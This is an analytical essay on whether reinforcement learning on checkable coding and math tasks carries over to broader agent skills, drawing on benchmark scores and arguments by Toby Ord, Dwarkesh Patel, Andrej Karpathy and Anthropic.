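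A narrower comparison is possible for autumn 2026 between scores on FrontierSWE v2, which tests coding agents, and AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can carry out business processes. The scores come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, except for Fable 5.1's AutomationBench score, which comes from Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both outlets give GPT-6 Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, which suggests that their scores come from the same version of the test.

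| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | AutomationBench (business processes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.3 | 31.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2 | 53.9 |

Between September and November, Anthropic's model gained 13.6 points in coding and 20.0 in business processes. In odds, which adjust for the different starting points, the increases are 1.8-fold and 2.3-fold, so business skill on this test clearly didn't lag behind coding. Strong transfer would produce this result, but training the new model on more business processes could too.

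The other two models' scores suggest that coding ability isn't the whole explanation. Gemini 4 Carbon is eight or nine points behind Fable 5.2 in coding but slightly ahead of it in business processes. GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Carbon in coding but far behind it in business processes. Direct practice is an obvious possible explanation for these differences. AutomationBench also tests routine processes, so it can't show whether a model has become better at deciding which market to enter.

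### What developers disclose about practice on professional work

Developers occasionally disclose some of their models' training. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. An expert comparing two reports will notice whether one follows the house style, so this training could directly raise the model's scores on office tasks. OpenAI also designed the model for jobs such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo. Some of its improvement at professional work therefore can't be attributed to code and math, although we can't tell how much from the disclosure.

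OpenAI's choice of tests also makes the results harder to interpret. The company wrote GDPval v2 and trains the models it tests, so it knows exactly which kinds of work it wants to improve. Even if it never trains on the test's own tasks, it can create many similar ones for training. That would be a sensible way to build a useful product, but it would make the test a poor measure of transfer from coding and math.

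Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved substantially at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. If the claim is accurate, the gain is a striking case of transfer to a new environment, but the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related robot tasks. Completing a set task in a simulation also has a clear measure of success, while writing a legal memo or choosing a research question does not.

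Failures are easier to interpret than successes because they put an upper limit on the combined effect of transfer and direct practice. But the two rejected papers don't show that there was no transfer, since an agent can improve a great deal and still fall short of a conference's standard.

A developer could measure the transfer without publishing its training data. It could train one copy of a model on code and math alone, and a second copy on code, math and tasks from all 44 occupations in GDPval. Experts would then grade both copies and the starting model on new tasks. The first copy's gain divided by the second's would be similar to the transfer share. A third copy, trained on only 34 of the occupations, would show whether that training improves work in the other ten. The companies have the models and the money to do this, and they already pay experts to grade the work.

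## Will more checkable training produce general agents?

Chetan Rane told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. A much larger supply of checkable tasks might produce agents that can learn almost any job, or agents that do a long list of practised tasks very well and little else. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours Podcast, counts uncertainty about which will happen among the main reasons informed people disagree about when AI will match humans' general abilities. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), he says AI companies may know from their own experiments how far the gains spread, but as far as he can tell they haven't published the results.

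### The case for broad transfer

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes the optimists' view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), although he doubts it. He says the companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach a model to make progress for weeks on an open-ended project, despite errors and ambiguity. An agent with that skill wouldn't need a training environment for each job, because it could learn the job from the documents, tools and feedback it found after starting.

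Researchers once treated translation, summarising and answering questions as separate problems, each with its own methods. Training large models to predict a huge variety of text then improved performance on all three. Optimists expect that training agents in varied environments will likewise make them better at many kinds of tasks.

The variety of training environments affects which habits are rewarded. Suppose an agent trains in 1,000 environments with the same number of tasks in each. A trick that works in only one of them, such as remembering where a certain file is kept, can raise the reward on 0.1% of the tasks, while reading error messages carefully can raise it on nearly all of them. With only one environment, both habits could raise the reward on every task, so training would not favour the general one.

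Learning within a session is the most ambitious part of the case. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns about an employer has to fit into its context, the text it can consider at once. Patel notes that new employees often take six months to become productive. If a context could hold six months of that experience, and training had taught the model to use it well, the model might never need to update its weights. Inefficient training would also matter less, because developers pay for it once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

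Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described how the general skills might arise. He wrote in his review of 2025 that models trained against automatic rewards in several environments "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says they learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they work it out. His examples are math and code puzzles, so his account supports the idea that models learn strategies as well as answers, but not the idea that those strategies help them write a business plan.

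Coding agents have also improved faster than some critics expected. According to Wiblin, the industry was preoccupied in October 2025 with arguments that agents couldn't do significant jobs without a major advance, such as continual learning (updating a model from its experience in use). Two months later, programmers were leaving Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on large projects. Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles and thinks that more data and computing power had simply made errors at each step rarer. This is a reason to be cautious about declaring a skill out of reach. But AI companies had made coding agents their top priority, so the improvement is evidence of how well direct practice can work, and only weak evidence about transfer.

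### What adding environments has achieved so far

Experiments with more environments give the optimists some support. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes training models in many synthetic environments with tools. Imitation training raised scores, averaged over three models, by 8.67 points on one test of using tools over several turns, 4.29 on a customer-service test and 11.57 on a third agent benchmark. Reinforcement learning then added more, but how much depended on the model. Larger models explored better, while small ones were more easily misled by noisy rewards and learned strategies that didn't work in new environments. If that pattern holds at much larger sizes, the results from small models in most published experiments understate how much the leading models can carry over to new tasks.

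*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems divided among four kinds of coding exercise. The second copy did better on math, which neither was trained on in these runs, despite having fewer problems. The greater variety of its problems may not fully explain this, because the two sets also came from different sources.

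Studies also use "environment scaling" to mean different things. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes collecting more attempts in one benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new worlds with different rules. Only the new worlds test whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar rules, and the paper warns that agents trained in a narrow set of environments often fail when the rules change. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers often vary the tasks and environments but keep the same harness, so an agent could train in thousands of settings and still depend on one way of issuing commands.

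A program scores the benchmarks in these experiments, so they test transfer to new environments but not to a new kind of reward. The same limit applies to Claude's improvement at Pokémon, which people cite in online debates about transfer. One sceptic suspected that Anthropic had trained Claude on the game, as companies might with any test that gets a lot of attention, but conceded when another participant pointed out that the public stream of Claude's games carried a notice denying this.

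The denial doesn't establish that the improvement came from practice at code, because it covers Pokémon games but not other video games, or other practice at reading a screen and remembering a plan. Successive Claude models also differ in size, how well they read images and how much they can keep in context, and they were probably all trained on guides to the games. Even if the improvement did come from practice at code, Pokémon has clear goals that a program could check, so this would be transfer to another checkable environment, much like the transfer between a simulated shop and a search engine.

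### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, expects the gains to stay narrow because each attempt provides so little information. He begins his argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) by comparing predicting text with passing a test.

A model that predicts text finds out the right answer after every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, which is the most a model could learn from a token at the very start. Later it can guess most of the next token from the context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. A pass-or-fail task gives the model one result at the end of the whole attempt. If the model passes with probability p, that result carries on average

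H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%.

| Training | Tokens before a result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, late in training | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reasoning problem, pass or fail | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Long agent task, pass or fail | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

On these figures, predicting text can provide 30,000 times as much information per token as a reasoning problem and three million times as much as a long agent task. Ord summarizes this as a reduction in information per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The gap widens as developers move to longer tasks. Ord cites a remark by the writer Steve Newman that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each.

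Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches a few things in great depth. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hoped that an agent trained on one Atari game would learn others more easily, but found that training on one usually got in the way of the next. Its Go agent could beat anyone at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. By contrast, text prediction taught models broadly. A model trained to get better at the topics its developers cared about also learned about Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction, because those were in the text too.

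Ord gives several caveats. The figures are ceilings, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Some bits are also more useful than others. For example, knowing whether a repair worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial credit can raise the ceiling only slightly. A task scored on 12 checks has 13 possible scores, so the score provides at most log₂(13), or 3.7 bits, for an attempt that might run to a million tokens.

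### What a few bits can select

The arithmetic is sound, but the inference that little information can produce only narrow skill is much weaker. DeepSeek's run had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. If each score meant only right or wrong, the model received at most 5.3 million bits, about two thirds of a megabyte. Yet its score on a math competition rose about fivefold during that run. That is too little information to have taught the model mathematics from scratch, but it was evidently enough to change how the model used the mathematics it had already read.

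Selecting an existing option takes far fewer bits than describing it from scratch. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one option in a million. Training needs many more because luck makes it hard to tell which habits helped. Still, if a model has already learned from human writing to check its work, a modest number of scores could make that habit common, and the small number of bits involved doesn't limit the habit to math.

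Experiments on small models show both broad and narrow effects. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 chat prompts, its coding score rose by 25 points. Their reward model's graded scores carry more information than pass/fail results, but 1,000 prompts is still very little training data. When they trained on math instead, conversation improved mostly in the early passes, and in Hu and colleagues' longer run only math kept improving. Training may quickly strengthen whatever general habits the model already has, and then make it more specialised.

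The Atari comparison is also imperfect. Those agents started without any knowledge of the world, so they had no general habits that training on game scores could reinforce. Xi and colleagues' language agents, which did have such knowledge, scored only about two points lower in their first environment after training in a second.

Ord's argument therefore gives much more reason to doubt that checkable training can teach models new knowledge than that it can help them apply existing skills more widely. Pass-or-fail scores are a very poor way to teach a model a country's tax law, which it could read in a few hundred pages, but they might still teach it to look up the law before giving advice.

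### Tasks that nobody can replay

Patel thinks a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many agents can attempt it repeatedly from the same starting point. Coding meets both conditions. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project with a missing feature and compare what they do. But they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them.

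Patel's evidence is that agents have been slow to learn computer use, or operating ordinary software and websites through the screen. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is as easy as checking whether code passes a test, so if checkability were enough, progress should have been similar. He accepts that there are other causes. Models see much less good visual material than text before reinforcement learning begins, and video fills their context quickly.

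More recent scores give some reason to doubt that progress is still slow. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's leading model gained more on AutomationBench, which tests business processes, than on a coding benchmark. Results on the Remote Labor Index had also risen quickly, partly because the researchers let agents operate graphical programs. Neither benchmark measures computer use alone, since an agent can often write code instead of clicking. The scores show that agents can improve quickly at work outside pure coding, but not whether their computer use has caught up.

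Patel expects computer use to improve a great deal once AI can build faithful copies of common applications, and suppliers already sell some copies. Faster progress therefore wouldn't refute him, but rapid improvement without such copies would count against him. Any period of slow progress is hard for the optimists to explain, because if skills transferred strongly from coding, agents should need the copies less.

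Developers have nothing to copy for some work, such as winning a lawsuit, getting a candidate elected or building a company. This work takes months or years of dealing with people who react to what the agent does. A developer can't rerun an election with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered. Patel concludes that an agent would have to learn such work from few examples, as people do, and that current training is very bad at this. He proposes that models learn from their daily use, which shows what organisations need and where the models make mistakes.

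Wiblin reports some early results from businesses run by AI. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business that starts with $500, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good human player would make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The contrast fits Patel's argument but is weak evidence for it, because most new cafés fail under human managers too, and a real café is harder than a simulation in many ways.

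Patel also draws a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it with long ones. If skill at short tasks doesn't extend to long ones, Patel asks, how would office exercises prepare an agent to build a business? He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about a technical limit on context. Results for Kimi K2.7 Code suggest otherwise, since its gains from coding practice extended to much longer tasks, although the test of those was small.

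### Uneven progress

Karpathy emphasizes verification. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes his general rule: "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". On this view, the training method should produce large gains in code and math and smaller ones in writing or consulting, so this difference doesn't mean that progress has stalled or that the gains in code aren't real.

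He uses the rule to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. People who try ChatGPT's free voice mode hear it fumble simple questions, while people who pay for OpenAI's coding agent can watch it reorganise an entire code base in an hour. Both groups accurately report what they saw, but they are talking about different products.

This example is weak evidence about training, though. Karpathy describes the free products as outdated, so the two people are using models of different ages, with different tools and very different amounts of computing time. A fair test would give the same model, at the same setting, a code base to reorganise and a piece of advice to write. Users do experience the gap he describes, but an unknown part of it would close if everyone had the better model.

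His rule is also compatible with his earlier remark about general strategies. A model could learn to plan by training on code, and so plan its essays somewhat better, but its essay writing could still fall further behind its coding each year because the model also practices coding directly.

### One curve or two

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argues that judgment is likely to follow the path that coding took. It says every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed the same curve. It suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The post also considers AI that develops its own successors, and Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes its forecast that systems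 could become capable of this "in the near future".

Ord reads the same period differently. According to the summary of a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks that recent leaps were concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards and that there is little theory of how AI would become superhuman at other tasks. An AI that learned to run a café the way models learned math would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He doesn't rule out that models will reach that level. When Wiblin suggested that AI would soon be choosing which mathematical questions are interesting, Ord said it might. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years away to more than a hundred.

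Anthropic's evidence for a single curve comes mostly from the kind of work the model has practiced most, and both of its "squishier" examples involve code. Its claim that Claude's code now matches human code in quality rests on what many Anthropic staff believe, and Anthropic acknowledges that they don't all agree. It is also unclear what it would mean for two skills to share a curve when one is measured as a length of time and the other as a percentage, which can't go above 100. Wiblin makes a similar point about tidy and messy work, which have no common scale for measuring whether the gap between them is growing.

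The best evidence on judgment is the test of next steps in research sessions, where the best model beat the human's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic picked 129 moments because the researcher then took a detour, and it says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. Wiblin reports that where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only 20% of the time. If people chose badly at one moment in five (an invented rate), a model would do better at about 29% of all moments (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). The improvement since November 2025 is still real progress, provided the Claude model judged the proposals fairly.

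Another of Anthropic's experiments fits either view. Agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and each method was scored on how much of the possible improvement it achieved. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They devised every experiment themselves, which takes more than routine coding. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

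Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce the judgment needed to choose problems. It thinks this may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI research can speed up without much transfer from checkable tasks to other work, but that wouldn't help someone who wants sound advice on a business plan. Models' progress on jokes and riddles doesn't settle whether checkable training produces general agents either, because models began to acquire those skills while developers were scaling up text prediction, the kind of training Ord credits with breadth.

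### What would tell these views apart

Even rough estimates of transfer are scarce. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that a model would need 3 to 10 times as many examples to learn a nearby unverifiable task, judging which of two proofs is clearer, through checkable tasks as through direct training. Another put the spillover to unverified tasks below 10%. Both figures are guesses, and they may be closer than they look. If gains grew in proportion to the number of examples, needing 10 times as many would mean that indirect training produced 10% of the gain from direct training. But if each tenfold increase in examples added five points, 1,000 direct examples would add 15 points, while 1,000 indirect ones, equivalent to 100 direct ones, would add 10, or 67% of the direct gain.

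For conversation, the multiple looks higher than the guess. A model that one group trained on 230,000 checkable questions scored below a model that Yin and colleagues trained on 1,000 chat prompts. That implies it would take more than 230 checkable questions to match one chat prompt, if any number would be enough. Chatting is further from math than judging proofs is, and the two groups used different methods.

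Ord's view predicts that scores on the benchmarks developers target will keep rising, while each new model improves less in fields they didn't target. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 discovered abilities that the developers hadn't known about. On his view, such discoveries should become rarer as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. To test these predictions, evaluators would need to keep a set of private tasks in obscure fields and give the same ones to each new model.

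If Patel is right, agents should improve slowly at a skill, however easy the results are to check, until somebody builds a realistic simulation of the setting that they can replay. Progress should jump soon after that. Steady improvement at lawsuits or sales campaigns without simulators or learning from real cases would be strong evidence against him. Anthropic's single curve implies that the 20% figure should rise with the others. If it stayed near 20% while coding scores kept rising, judgment would not be on the same curve as coding.

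If training transfers broadly, a model that practises in more fields should need fewer examples for each new one, until it can pick up a field from a few demonstrations within a session. Very capable products alone wouldn't show this kind of transfer, because developers could build them without it. Participants in another forum debate described a company that finds a valuable skill its models lack, builds environments for it, adds them to the next training run and starts again. A sceptic there compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, into which specialists programmed their knowledge rule by rule. With or without transfer, progress would look much the same from outside for years, with every new model better at more jobs. But without transfer, the five-hundredth occupation would need about as many new environments as the fifth.
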